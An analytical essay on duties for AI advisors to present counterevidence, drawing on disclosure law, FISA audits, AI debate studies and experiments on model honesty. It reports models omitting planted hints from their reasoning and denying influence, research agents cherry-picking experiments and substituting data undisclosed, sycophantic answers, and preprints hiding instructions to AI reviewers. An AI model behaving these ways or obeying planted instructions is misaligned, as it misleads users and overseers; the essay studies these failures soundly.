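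### Can a language model do the reading?

Much of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's case depends on how much time and effort reading takes, and with language models it takes very little of either. A model can easily add twenty numbers, and processing a mortgage application won't make it skip the second feature of a furnace.

There is some direct evidence that language models can help people understand disclosures. In *Empowering Users in Digital Privacy Management through Interactive LLM-Based Agents*, Sun, Zhou and Jiang (2025) gave some of their 100 participants a language model that explained websites' privacy policies. Those participants scored 2.6 out of 3 on a comprehension test, compared with 1.8 for people without the model, and took about 6 minutes instead of 16. Better comprehension doesn't necessarily mean that they then made better choices about their privacy.

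He and Bu used a language model to classify the policies of all 5,114 journals and a second model to check the results. People settled the disagreements, most of which involved policies described as "open" or "liberal" that required disclosure in a later clause. A clever seller could deliberately write something more misleading. Two models and human review handled the journal policies well enough, but a buyer using one model without human review might have been told only what the friendly opening sentence said.

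Summaries introduce their own errors. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared thousands of summaries by ten models with the original texts. The models often turned a limited finding into a general one, even when told to be accurate, and their summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to overgeneralise. Developers have since replaced those models, so the rate may be quite different now. The type of error matters more than the rate, because a lost qualification such as "in patients under 60" may be what the disclosure rule was meant to convey to someone deciding whether to take a drug.

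Advisors can also write disclosures to suit the AI models that summarise them. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that researchers had hidden instructions in 17 preprints, in white text or tiny type, telling any AI reviewer to give a positive review. This trick is crude and easy to catch once people know about it. A firm could instead test fifty wordings of a warning on the popular models and publish the one they summarise most favourably. That would be much harder to catch and might not break any rule.

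The receiver still has to ask the right question. Ashton warns that an analyst who asks a model whether data meet a statistical method's assumptions may get a confident yes, because models tend to give the answer the user seems to want. She also cites 2026 work by Shaw and Nave on "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt a model's output with very little scrutiny. A buyer who asks "This furnace looks fine, doesn't it?" could come away more confident than if she had stopped reading on page three.

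I think the case against long disclosures is weaker now that models can read them with little effort, especially for obscurity and flooding, where the facts are on the page but take effort to find. A patent office could have a model rank 300 references by relevance today, and an examiner could check the top ten. Faster reading helps much less with the author who never mentions AI, or the coin advisor who adds $4 after disclosing his bonus. A model can't summarise what the advisor left out, and a furnace buyer who has it read the entire annex of several hundred pages won't learn about a test report the salesman never included.

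## Should an AI advisor have to present the strongest evidence against its advice?

Someone who asks an AI model which furnace to buy may get three true facts in favour of one furnace and nothing about its heat exchanger. She can't tell from the answer whether the model found no faults or left them out. A counterevidence duty would require the model to include the strongest evidence against its recommendation. This is easier to ask of a model than of a salesman, because the model can write the extra paragraph in seconds.

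### Who proposes it?

Nobody appears to have proposed a binding duty for AI advisors to present the strongest evidence against their advice. The closest idea is a design proposal by Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* He argued that people tend either to ignore a computer's recommendations or to follow them blindly, and that adding explanations hadn't solved this. He proposed that decision-support tools give the evidence for and against whatever the person is considering instead of making recommendations, an approach he called evaluative AI. A doctor who suspected pneumonia would ask for the evidence on both sides of that diagnosis and then decide for herself. This goes further than a duty to present counterevidence, since the tool makes no recommendation at all, but it doesn't oblige anyone to build such tools.

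OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave, using fixed rules and defaults that users or developers can override. Its rule against lying also covers deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. But the blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists that rule and the rule to assume an objective point of view among the user-level rules in the February 2025 version. Both are therefore defaults, and if an app's developer overrides them, its users may not get the balance they expect.

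Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) comes closer to banning selective presentation outright. It says that Claude, the company's model, should never create a false impression, including through selective emphasis or technically true statements. It also asks Claude to be forthright by volunteering information the user would want, but other considerations can outweigh this duty. A model that hides a cracked heat exchanger to make a sale would break the first rule, while one that merely doesn't mention it might break only the second. On contested questions, the constitution asks for balanced information but warns against false balance. It doesn't ask Claude to attach the best counterevidence to every recommendation.

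These are companies' rules for their own products. Anthropic says it doesn't intend the constitution as a rigid legal document. OpenAI has published tests of how well its models follow the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes the tests as covering defaults on honesty, among much else. So the company that writes the rule also measures compliance with it, and neither document gives a user who gets a one-sided answer a regulator to complain to.

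### How much can one counterfact tell the buyer?

An example shows what the duty can and can't do. Suppose a furnace is equally likely to be good or poor, and the model tells the buyer three independent facts in its favour. Each is three times as likely to be true of a good furnace as of a poor one (a likelihood ratio of 3). The odds that the furnace is good are then $3\times3\times3$, or 27 to 1, and the buyer is 96% sure.

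Now the model has to add the strongest fact against the furnace, and this one is three times as likely to be true of a poor furnace. The odds fall to 9 to 1, or 90%. That is the right answer if it is the only fact against the furnace. If there are $n$ such facts, all independent and equally strong, the true odds are $27/3^n$:

| Facts against the furnace | Odds after hearing one | Odds after hearing all |
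|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 to 1 (90%) | 9 to 1 (90%) |
| 2 | 9 to 1 (90%) | 3 to 1 (75%) |
| 3 | 9 to 1 (90%) | Even (50%) |
| 4 | 9 to 1 (90%) | 1 to 3 (25%) |
| 5 | 9 to 1 (90%) | 1 to 9 (10%) |

The model has complied with the duty in every row. The buyer learns that no omitted fact is stronger than the one she heard, but not how many there are. If, after everything she has heard, she considers each number from one to five equally likely, her estimate should be the average of the last column, 50%. A naive buyer instead goes from 96% to 90%, so the duty has corrected about an eighth of her mistake.

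It would also help the buyer a great deal if the advisor told her how many facts count against the furnace. In this example, the strongest has a likelihood ratio of 3, and hearing it leaves the odds at 9 to 1 in the furnace's favor. If there is only one other fact, the odds can't be worse than 3 to 1, and she may be happy to buy without hearing it. If there are five facts in total, the odds could be anywhere from 1 to 9 up to nearly 9 to 1, so she knows she should ask for the rest.

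But someone has to decide what counts as one fact. Twelve owners' complaints may all concern the same faulty batch, which makes them closer to one fact than to twelve, and a model could lump five separate faults together as "some owners report problems". A statement of coverage would be harder to fudge, for example "I read two independent test reports and the 40 latest owner reviews, and found five separate faults". The buyer could check some of that, although a model may not be able to describe its own search accurately.

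The duty works much better when a single fact can decide the matter. If the strongest fact against the furnace is a recall notice that is a hundred times as likely for a poor furnace as for a good one, disclosing it moves the odds from 27 to 1 in favour to about 4 to 1 against, and she hardly needs to know about the noisy fan as well.

The duty is worse than no duty if the model mislabels a weak fact as the strongest. Suppose there are five facts against the furnace, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, but the model presents a trivial drawback with a ratio of 1.2. A careful buyer who believed it would reason that none of the five could be stronger than that, so the odds in the furnace's favor must be at least 11 to 1, when they are really 1 to 9. Without the duty, she would at least have wondered what she hadn't heard. One advantage of the false ranking over silence is that anyone who finds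 a stronger fact in the model's sources can show that the ranking was wrong.

### Lawyers who appear without an opponent

Lawyers already have a duty of this kind in one situation, but ordinarily they don't have to help the other side. The North Carolina State Bar's *98 Formal Ethics Opinion 1*, for example, concluded that a lawyer didn't have to give the administrative law judge a physician's letter that hurt his client's case.

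A lawyer's duty to disclose changes in an ex parte proceeding, where only one side appears, such as a request for an emergency order. Rule 3.3(d) of the American Bar Association's model rules, in the wording the Nebraska Judicial Branch publishes, requires the lawyer to tell the court "all material facts known to the lawyer" that the court needs to make an informed decision, including adverse ones. *Candor in Ex Parte Proceedings* explains that the judge depends entirely on that lawyer because there is no opponent to supply contrary facts.

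A person who acts on the advice of a single AI model alone is in much the same position as that judge. Someone who also reads reviews and talks to two installers is closer to a judge who hears both sides. The case for a duty is therefore strongest where people rely on one model and don't check its advice, which may be how many people use AI models.

The lawyer's duty is broader than the one proposed for AI. It covers every material fact, so it would have required disclosure of all five faults in the furnace example. But it covers only facts the lawyer knows. The rule doesn't require him to investigate, so he can choose not to find out.

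### What happened in surveillance cases

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 lets the FBI ask a special court for permission to search or wiretap people it suspects of working for a foreign power. The target isn't represented and rarely gets to challenge the order afterwards. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Accuracy Concerns Regarding FBI Matters Submitted to the FISC*, the court's rules and FBI policy required applications to contain all material facts, though the court's rules didn't define "material".

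The duty failed badly in the government's four applications to surveil Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court issued *In re Accuracy Concerns Regarding FBI Matters Submitted to the FISC* in response to reports that FBI personnel had given false information to the Justice Department lawyers who handle these applications, and had withheld facts that hurt the FBI's case. For example, the applications kept relying on reports by Christopher Steele, a paid source, after his own main source had contradicted him on several critical points.

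The lawyers couldn't disclose what the agents hadn't told them. In the court's view, misleading the lawyers amounted to misleading the court. An AI advisor could be in the lawyers' position without anyone noticing. If a furnace maker builds a shopping assistant and gives the model only the company's brochures, the model can honestly present the strongest counterevidence it has, but that may be a minor drawback, such as the choice of colours. A duty on the model alone wouldn't prevent this, so the duty would also need to cover the company that decides what the model can see.

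Since 2001, the FBI has had a procedure for keeping its applications accurate. Agents must compile a "Woods File" with a document to support every factual statement in an application, and a supervisor must sign a form confirming that he has checked it. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2020) reported on 29 applications from eight field offices, which the auditors selected by judgement rather than at random. The FBI couldn't find the original file for four of them. The other 25 all had problems, about 20 each on average.

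The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) gives the full results. By then, the Justice Department had notified the court of 209 errors in the 29 applications. In another 209 places, the file did not adequately support a statement, but the FBI later found support elsewhere. Of more than 7,000 applications over five years, at least 183 had missing or incomplete files. Supervisors had signed the forms, but the auditors generally found no other evidence that they had checked anything.

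These figures may make the applications sound worse than they were. The FBI pointed out that the first 14 applications contained about 2,651 factual statements, of which it had flagged 64, or 2.4%. The department considered only four of the 209 errors material, and concluded that none of them affected whether the court had grounds to approve the surveillance. The Inspector General didn't make his own judgement on that.

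Nobody was routinely looking for omissions, which matters more for a counterevidence duty. The Woods procedures require checking that a document supports each statement in the application, but not whether the application omits something that helps the target. The auditors didn't look for such omissions either. Even so, two of the four material errors that came to light were omissions. One application included the target's statement of support for an organisation but left out evidence that he had made it to provoke a response from law enforcement.

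Many AI products now link each statement in an answer to a source, much as a Woods File does. Users can check what the model said, but an answer can be one-sided even when every link supports its statement.

Justice Department lawyers began checking a sample of applications for completeness in May 2020, almost twenty years after the Woods procedures started. Officials told the auditors that these reviews took a lot of time but had already proved useful. The Washington Times (2020) reported that agents must also attest that they have disclosed anything that could cast doubt on their information or on the grounds for surveillance. This comes close to a duty to disclose counterevidence, but it only adds another signature to those supervisors were already providing.

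The audit also found that the FBI had presented its own record selectively. The FBI told the court that it had accounted for all its Woods Files, without mentioning how many it had just had to rebuild. In a press statement, it gave misspellings and slightly wrong dates as examples of the 201 minor errors known at the time, although 124 of them were of other kinds, such as unsupported facts or statements that didn't match their source.

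The Inspector General thought agents and supervisors close to a case were prone to confirmation bias, and asked the FBI to consider having someone independent verify the file. The same could apply to AI, since a model that has just recommended a furnace may not be the best one to look for the furnace's faults.

### A second AI to argue the other side

Courts usually rely on an opponent to bring out adverse facts, and Milgrom and Roberts showed that this can work even for a naive listener if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Researchers have tried this approach with AI. In a typical experiment, a judge answers a question about a story she hasn't read. In a debate, two advisors who have read it argue for different answers, while in a "consultancy" a single advisor argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time.

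*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi, Rein and colleagues, 2023) used human advisors. Judges got 84% of questions right after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) used language models as debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 60% without help. Weaker models acting as judges were right 76% of the time with debate and 48% without help.

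*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel, Kramár and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger set of tests that used weaker models as judges, with less encouraging results. Debate beat consultancy on every task. Compared with having the judge answer the question alone, debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results were otherwise mixed. The first case is the relevant one for selective presentation, where the advisor holds evidence that the receiver hasn't seen.

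The consultancy figures probably overstate how much a second advisor adds in ordinary use. Experimenters make the lone advisor defend a wrong answer half the time, whereas a good model would usually choose a right one. Kenton and colleagues also let the advisors choose which answer to defend, and judges still accepted wrong answers less often in debate than in consultancy.

Later work moved from stories to subjects people already have opinions about. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka, Suvarna and colleagues had people judge claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Debate improved their accuracy by 4% to 10% over a single AI advisor. Sceptics improved, though less than people who started with mainstream views.

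A simpler method is to have one model write both sides. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2023), 80 people checked factual claims. When a model explained why a claim was true or false, people relied on it too much when it was wrong. Showing them an explanation for each side reduced this, but it can also make people doubt the model when it is right, and they did no better overall than people who used a search engine.

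Two AI advisors are also less independent than two lawyers. If both are copies of the same model or have read the same brochures, they may miss the same fault.

An advisor who expects a second opinion may also change his own advice. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models an advisor who knows roughly what the receiver's AI assistant will say but not whether she will ask it. Suppose a salesman wants a buyer to believe that a furnace will save her $1,000 a year, and her assistant would say $600. She knows nothing about furnaces and gives the two sources equal weight. By the paper's formula, the salesman should claim $1,080 if there is a 50% chance that she will ask the assistant, and $1,400 if she certainly will. In the second case, she averages $1,400 and $600 and arrives at the $1,000 he wanted.

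The buyer in this model takes both figures at face value. A salesman who can't lie couldn't make up a figure of $1,400, but he could still choose a more flattering comparison. The coin advisors did something similar when they had to disclose their bonuses, which suggests that a duty to add one opposing fact could make the rest of the answer more one-sided. An AI model has no reason of its own to do this, but a company that tunes its assistant to increase sales might produce the same effect unintentionally.

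### Does a model mention that its sources disagree?

A duty to present contrary evidence would be easy to write into a model's instructions, but the model might not follow them. Assefa and Cho (2026), in *Hidden Commitment*, gave small language models a question and two documents with incompatible answers. In their main test, they told a version of Qwen with 0.8 billion parameters to describe any conflict between the documents before answering. It did so in only 35.3% of 1,500 cases. When one document dated the first Pokémon game to 1996 and the other to 1989, for example, the model answered 1989 without mentioning 1996.

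The 35.3% combines two kinds of answer. In 22.4% of cases, the model described the conflict and declined to choose. In the remaining 13% or so, it described the conflict and favoured one document. The second kind is often better for someone who wants advice, as long as the model picks the better source.

Assefa and Cho could also tell almost perfectly which document the model was using from the numbers it computed while producing its answer. When they shifted those numbers in one direction, the share of answers that came from the second document rose from 52% to 75%. A separate, weaker signal, found later in the computation, indicated whether the model would mention the conflict. So a model can use one source without showing in its answer that the sources disagree.

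They then took 109 cases in which the model had ignored the instruction and couldn't have answered from memory, and adjusted its internal activity to encourage disclosure. The model mentioned the conflict in 46 of them, but 56 answers remained one-sided. The method could be more useful for detecting one-sided answers than for correcting them. A company could flag answers that mention no conflict when the internal signal shows that the model firmly chose between conflicting sources.

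I wouldn't read much into the 35.3% itself. The models most people consult are much larger and follow instructions much better. Assefa and Cho ran their main checks on only one other model, also tiny, and used another AI model to judge whether each answer disclosed the conflict. Their test was also easy in one way, because the model was given both documents, whereas a furnace advisor would first have to find the unfavourable one.

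### Weak objections, invented ones and false balance

An advisor that must argue against itself can choose an objection that is easy to answer. O'Keefe (1999), in *How to Handle Opposing Arguments in Persuasive Messages*, pooled earlier experiments and found that messages that raised an objection and refuted it were more persuasive than one-sided messages. Outside advertising, messages that raised an objection without refuting it were less persuasive than one-sided ones. A duty that allowed the advisor to rebut its own counterevidence could therefore make its advice more persuasive, whether or not the advice was sound.

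Banning rebuttals isn't a good solution, because some counterevidence is misleading and a user should know why. The North Carolina opinion calls it good lawyering to disclose adverse evidence and explain why the court should give it little weight. A better rule would make the model first present the objection in a form its supporters would accept, then reply separately. A second model could check whether the first had picked a strong objection. In the furnace example, a second model that found the recall notice would show that the noisy fan was a poor choice of objection.

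AI models can also raise baseless objections. In *Hallucinated scepticism*, Guttenbeil (2026), a lawyer, describes asking AI models to attack his own documents. He says they almost always invent weaknesses, often citing points the document has already addressed and sometimes points they have just praised as strengths. They concede when he objects, but he finds that they start to engage with the text only after three to five such exchanges.

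This is one lawyer's experience, and he gives no count of how often it happens. But a duty could easily make the problem worse, because it requires an objection to every recommendation, even when no serious one exists. If a model invents a fault with a likelihood ratio of 3, a buyer who believes it will lower her odds from 27:1 to 9:1 for no reason. Guttenbeil notes that anyone can look up an invented court case in minutes, while only someone who knows the subject or reads the whole document can recognise an invented weakness.

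Two of his remedies would fit into a disclosure duty. The model should have to quote the passage it is criticising, so that the user can check the objection. It should also be free to answer that it found no real weakness. The second remedy creates an obvious loophole, since "no significant counterevidence" could become the standard last line of every answer. That line would be more informative if the model also had to list where it had searched.

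Presenting a genuine objection can still create false balance. Suppose the evidence that a vaccine is safe gives odds of 10,000 to 1, and the strongest study against it has a likelihood ratio of 3 against safety. The odds should fall to about 3,300 to 1. But a reader who sees one paragraph for and one against may conclude that experts are evenly split, which is further from the truth than what she would have believed if the model had left the study out. For the furnace with five faults, the same layout would have moved her towards the truth, because the evidence there is more evenly balanced than the original three facts suggested.

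An AI advisor needs to present the counterevidence and explain how much it should change the reader's mind. One line such as "This study is real, but twelve larger ones found no such effect" prevents most of the confusion about how much the counterevidence matters. However, the reader must then rely on the advisor's judgement again, and a biased advisor can use the same words to play down a serious fault. Readers can at least check a claim that twelve larger studies exist, unlike a remark that most experts aren't worried.

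### Would a warning do instead?

Warning people that an AI's answer may be selective would be simpler. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested this on 3,208 Americans in two experiments. Participants gave their opinion on a political issue, talked to a model instructed to change it, and gave their opinion again. Some first read a short warning that models can be prompted to persuade and may emphasise one side of an issue.

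The warning cut the change in opinion by about 48%, with a margin of error from 37% to 60%. That reduction was about two points on a 100-point scale, because the conversations hadn't changed opinions much. General trust in AI fell by less than one point, which wasn't statistically significant. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

In the second experiment, some people also learned which way the AI would argue, but this made no significant difference. That is surprising, because the results of the disclosure models depend heavily on whether people know what the advisor wants. But most participants could probably tell which way the AI was arguing after three exchanges.

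A warning avoids several problems of a counterevidence duty. The model doesn't have to rank anything, it can't invent an objection, and an inspector can easily check whether the warning is there. But the warning gives people no information about the issue itself. Suppose it halved the effect of the three favourable facts on the furnace buyer, leaving her at 73% instead of 96%. She would be at 73% whether the furnace had no faults or five, when she should be at 96% with none and 10% with five. Orchinik and Rand accept that the aim should be to make people more discerning rather than more sceptical in general, but they didn't test whether the warning also weakens the effect of accurate advice.

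They measured the effect of a warning that people read once, just before a conversation. A user who saw the same warning above every answer for a year would probably stop reading it, but a counterfact about the particular furnace would be new each time.

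## Can an AI system's account of its own search be relied on?

An AI advisor that recommends a furnace could add a line such as "I read two test reports and 40 owner reviews, and found five faults". That line helps the buyer only if it is true. She can ask the model what it did, or she can look at the log, which is the surrounding software's record of the pages the model opened and the programs it ran. A search duty could rest on either. The model's own account is short and easy to read, but it may not match what happened. The log is less likely to be wrong because the software records each step as it occurs, but it may run to thousands of lines, and it covers only what passes through that software.

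### What models leave out of their reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested whether that reasoning mentions things that could have swayed the answer. In the main experiment, 11 models were given multiple-choice questions, each with a planted hint that pointed to a wrong answer. Some hints looked like a computer tag marking that answer as verified, and others claimed that a user who was usually right believed it was correct.

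The models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials when told only to think step by step, and in 21.8% when also told that researchers were monitoring and logging their reasoning. Chance could easily explain the difference. Rates ranged from 2% for GPT-5.2 to 57% for Qwen3-235B, which had far fewer trials than the others, and newer models may behave differently. When asked afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, the models answered yes about 99% of the time. Mehta infers that they saw the hints and chose not to report them, but concedes that the question itself may have prompted some of the yes answers.

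Mehta also concludes that about 80% of influences on a model's answer go unreported. That overstates the result, because a hint that a model ignores hasn't influenced it. In one example, the model correctly explains that GDP stands for gross domestic product and doesn't mention a tag that claimed otherwise, an omission that does the reader little harm. By the published counts, models chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint in about 10% of the trials where nobody had told them to report hints, and they would have made some of those mistakes without the hint.

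Even 10% is a lot for a buyer who relies on the reasoning to learn what shaped the advice. Asking afterwards may not help her much either, since Mehta classes 317 of those 382 silent cases as denials in the follow-up. Nearly every model reported noticing the hint, so most of these were presumably denials that it had any influence.

How often models mention a hint also depends on the kind of hint. In further trials, models followed a hint citing a textbook 41% of the time and mentioned it 72% of the time. When the hint was the supposed belief of a usually correct user, they followed it 45% of the time but mentioned it only 44% of the time. A buyer who tells her AI advisor which furnace she likes is giving it the second kind of hint.

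### The cost of forcing an admission

Mehta then told the models to check each question for hints, state any they found and say whether they would follow them. The models now mentioned the hint every time, and 85% to 90% of the time in a later test with more kinds of hint. But given the same instruction, they also reported hints in 68% of 220 questions that contained none.

An admission is very weak evidence at that rate. Suppose half of all questions contain a hint and the model reports every one. When the model reports a hint, the probability that the question contains one rises from 50% to only 59%.

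The 68% may be too high. Mehta detected mentions with a program that searched for words such as "hint", "notice" and "metadata", and didn't check its results against human judgments. If the program also scored the questions without hints, it would have counted "I notice no hints here" as a report of a hint.

The instruction to report hints may also make models' answers less accurate. In a separate comparison, correct answers fell from 44% to 28% with the instruction, and answers that followed the wrong hint rose from 30% to 53%. Mehta suggests that writing about a hint makes it more prominent to the model. The questions may have differed in difficulty between the two conditions, so the true effect could be smaller. But if the effect is real, a furnace advisor that has to declare every sponsored page it read could end up relying on those pages more.

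### Training a model to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes a method that changes the model's training rather than its instructions. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest*, the model answers and then receives a separate request for a confession, in which it reports how well it followed its instructions, whether it cut corners and what it was unsure about. During training, the confession is rewarded only for honesty, and admitting a shortcut doesn't reduce the reward for the answer. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* reports that Joglekar, Chen, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and that it revealed its violations when asked.

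The furnace seller had to publish a bad test result, which lost him money and gave him a reason not to test. Reducing a model's reward whenever it admitted a shortcut would similarly encourage it to hide shortcuts. OpenAI's design avoids this because the model loses no reward by confessing. Unlike Mehta's instruction, it should also discourage false admissions, as long as the grader can recognise them.

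That grading is the hard part, because the grader has to know what the model really did in order to reward honesty. This is easy if researchers set a trap, or if the log shows that the model changed a test to make its program pass. It is harder if the model read one report on a furnace and didn't look for a second. A confession also can't include a mistake that the model hasn't detected. After training, a user sees a confession only if the company that runs the advisor asks for one and passes it on.

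### What the log adds to the finished paper

AI systems that carry out research provide the best evidence on logs, because they run many experiments and then write a paper about a few of them. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. The study used a new puzzle, in which a program has to learn a hidden rule about coloured shapes, so that neither system could have seen the answers before.

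Researchers first gave each system 20 datasets and told it to choose four to test its method on. Agent Laboratory picked the first four on the list 82% of the time, whatever order the datasets were in. When the researchers gave The AI Scientist v2 the best previous score on each dataset, 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when they didn't. A reader of the resulting paper would see the four datasets but not know how the system had chosen them.

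Both systems sometimes replaced the data as well. Luo and colleagues had given 20% or 30% of the examples the wrong label, so a method that used the data as provided should not score much above 80% or 70%, respectively. The AI Scientist v2 reported at least 97% in four of its 20 runs. It had used a small sample of the data or made up its own examples, and its papers sometimes didn't disclose this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its runs, and neither paper mentioned it. Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system had trained on the test data.

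The most serious flaw was in how the systems chose which experiment to report. In machine learning, researchers hold back some test data and use it once, to see how well the finished method works. If they try many methods on it and report the winner, part of the winner's score is luck. Luo and colleagues gave each system five finished experiments to choose from, then swapped the test scores so that the experiment with the worst training results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never chose that experiment before the swap, but chose it 49% of the time afterward. For Agent Laboratory, the figure rose from 1% to 10%.

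They then had another AI model look for four kinds of flaw, with 200 projects for each, half of them flawed. It saw either the paper alone or the paper with the logs and code:

| Flaw | Correct verdicts, paper alone | Correct verdicts, with logs and code | Sound projects wrongly flagged, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of datasets | 58% | 73% | 42% |
| Test data leaking into training | 46% | 80% | 22% |
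| Misleading measure of success | 49% | 74% | 29% |
| Reporting the luckiest experiment | 54% | 70% | 27% |
| All four | 51% | 74% | 30% |

With only the paper, the auditor did no better than chance, which is strong evidence that reviewers can't detect a selective search by reading the paper more carefully. With more than the paper, its accuracy was 74%, which isn't enough to reject a paper automatically. It caught 78% of the flawed projects. When half of the projects are flawed, about 72% of those it flags are flawed. If only one project in ten were flawed, that would fall to 22%, and an editor would have to investigate more than four flagged papers, on average, to find one real problem.

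The auditor may also do worse in practice than these figures suggest. Some flaws were rare in the real projects, so Luo and colleagues planted them by hand, for example by changing a program so that the training data included the test data. Accidental flaws may be harder to spot. But their auditor was a mid-2025 version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a newer model might do better with the same logs.

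### Opposite conclusions without an obvious mistake

The logs in that study helped because the systems had done something wrong. An advisor can also mislead by choosing among analyses that are all reasonable. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) gave AI agents survey data and asked whether immigration affects support for the welfare state. Some agents' instructions included a short paragraph stating a belief that it reduces support, while others' included one stating a belief that it doesn't. Every agent was told to analyse the data rigorously, and none was told to reach a particular result. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 as its answer.

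The two groups tended to report opposite effects. The gap between their average estimates was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views who analysed the same data. A smaller gap remained when Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures to remove any real effect. Agents with opposing beliefs also disagreed about coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and weight.

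An AI reviewer passed 86% of 160 final analyses, and a majority of human experts passed 78% of a sample of 40. The reviewers saw about as much detail as a published paper usually gives. The experts often disagreed with one another about individual analyses, so their approval doesn't show that each analysis was sound.

Because the software recorded every attempt, Miao and colleagues could see how the disagreement arose. In the first round, the two groups got nearly the same results. The gap widened over the next nine rounds as the agents used earlier results to decide what to try next, and widened again when they picked their final answer. For example, two agents each found a small negative effect and responded in different ways, either of which could have come from a careful researcher. The one that expected a negative effect described it as a consistent pattern, while the other attributed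 it to differences between countries and planned an analysis to remove those differences.

Readers can therefore learn more from a log about the agent's final choice than about what it never tried. They could see that an agent had fitted 100 models and reported the most favourable, and correct for that. But if the agent had spent ten rounds in the part of the search space that gave favourable results, all 100 results could lean the same way.

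### Locating a result among the possible ones

Miao and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't depend on the advisor's own log. If the receiver has the data, she can send out her own agents to find out what other reasonable analyses would have shown. The m-value (short for "multiverse value") measures how far the reported result lies from the rest. For the immigration question, they calculated it in four steps:

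1. A model wrote instructions for three kinds of agent, with beliefs on either side of the question or no stated belief.
2. Twenty agents of each kind fitted about 100 models each, and the software kept all of them, some 6,000 in total.
3. Another model removed the analyses with serious errors, which left 4,392.
4. For any reported result, they found the share of these analyses that were at least as extreme in the same direction, and doubled it.

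Write $t_0$ for the reported result and $T$ for the result of an analysis drawn at random from the 4,392. Then

$$m = 2\min\{\Pr(T\le t_0),\ \Pr(T\ge t_0)\}.$$

For a given analysis, a p-value measures how often chance would produce a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect. An m-value measures how extreme a result is compared with those from other analyses of the same data. One human team reported a negative effect with a Z-statistic of −12.2, which means the estimate was more than 12 standard errors below zero; about 2 in either direction is enough for statistical significance. Its p-value was tiny, but its m-value was 0.03, so only about 1.5% of the agents' analyses were as strongly negative.

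The reference set cost about $100, and anyone can use it to check any claim about the same question and data. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt it with a different company's model, the order of the human results by m-value was nearly the same.

How often would this catch an advisor who searched selectively? Suppose he draws analyses at random from the same set, reports the most favourable and says nothing about the rest. If the receiver is suspicious of any m-value below 0.05, the chance that she flags his report is:

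| Analyses he tried | Chance that the m-value is below 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 22% |
| 20 | 40% |
| 100 | 92% |

The m-value works best when an advisor searches extensively and reports the most extreme result. A cleverer advisor would stop earlier, at a less extreme result. The middle 95% of the agents' Z-statistics ran from −5.3 to 2.9, and 71% of the estimates were negative. An advisor could therefore report a positive effect with a Z-statistic of 2.8, which is statistically significant, and still have an m-value above 0.05. The receiver would do better to look at the whole spread of results. If she knows that 71% of reasonable analyses give negative estimates, she has good reason to doubt the advisor even though he passes the test.

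A low m-value isn't proof of selection either. The unusual analysis may be the only one that handles a problem in the data correctly, and an agent that doesn't know the right method can't include it in the reference set. Miao and colleagues found that 13.5% of 897 human analyses had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected from random draws from the agents' set, and they take this as a sign of selective reporting. But about a fifth of the human analyses used kinds of statistical model that the agents never tried, so the excess may instead reflect differences in how people and agents work. The 42 human teams also reported an average of about 21 analyses each, so these weren't all single results that a team had picked as its best.

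Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the reference set depends on which agents, beliefs and prompts produced it. It also provides no check on the data themselves. If a furnace maker deletes the winter months from its fuel records before handing them over, every agent will analyse the same flattering records, and the maker's claim will look typical.

### Logs afterwards, or a plan beforehand?

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require full logs and code with every paper that an AI system produces. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, want publishers to require an analysis package that others can run, and to encourage reviewers to use an agent to try to refute the main claim. They had two agents analyse the same American health survey. The agent told to find a link between vitamin D and depression found a small but highly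 significant one ($p=0.0006$), while the agent told to find no link found none ($p=0.855$). Although this is only one pair of runs, it supports their view that a good-looking analysis shows little until somebody has tried to overturn it.

Other proposals would make researchers commit to a plan before the search begins. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, covers studies in which AI models replace human participants, and a researcher can reword a prompt or switch models in seconds. She used 2,430 combinations of model, wording and other choices to test whether models' estimates drift towards a number they have just been shown. The effect was strong, absent or reversed, depending on the combination. Her template requires researchers to record the exact model version and prompts, list in advance every variant they plan to test, and disclose how many prompts and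 models they tried while preparing the study.

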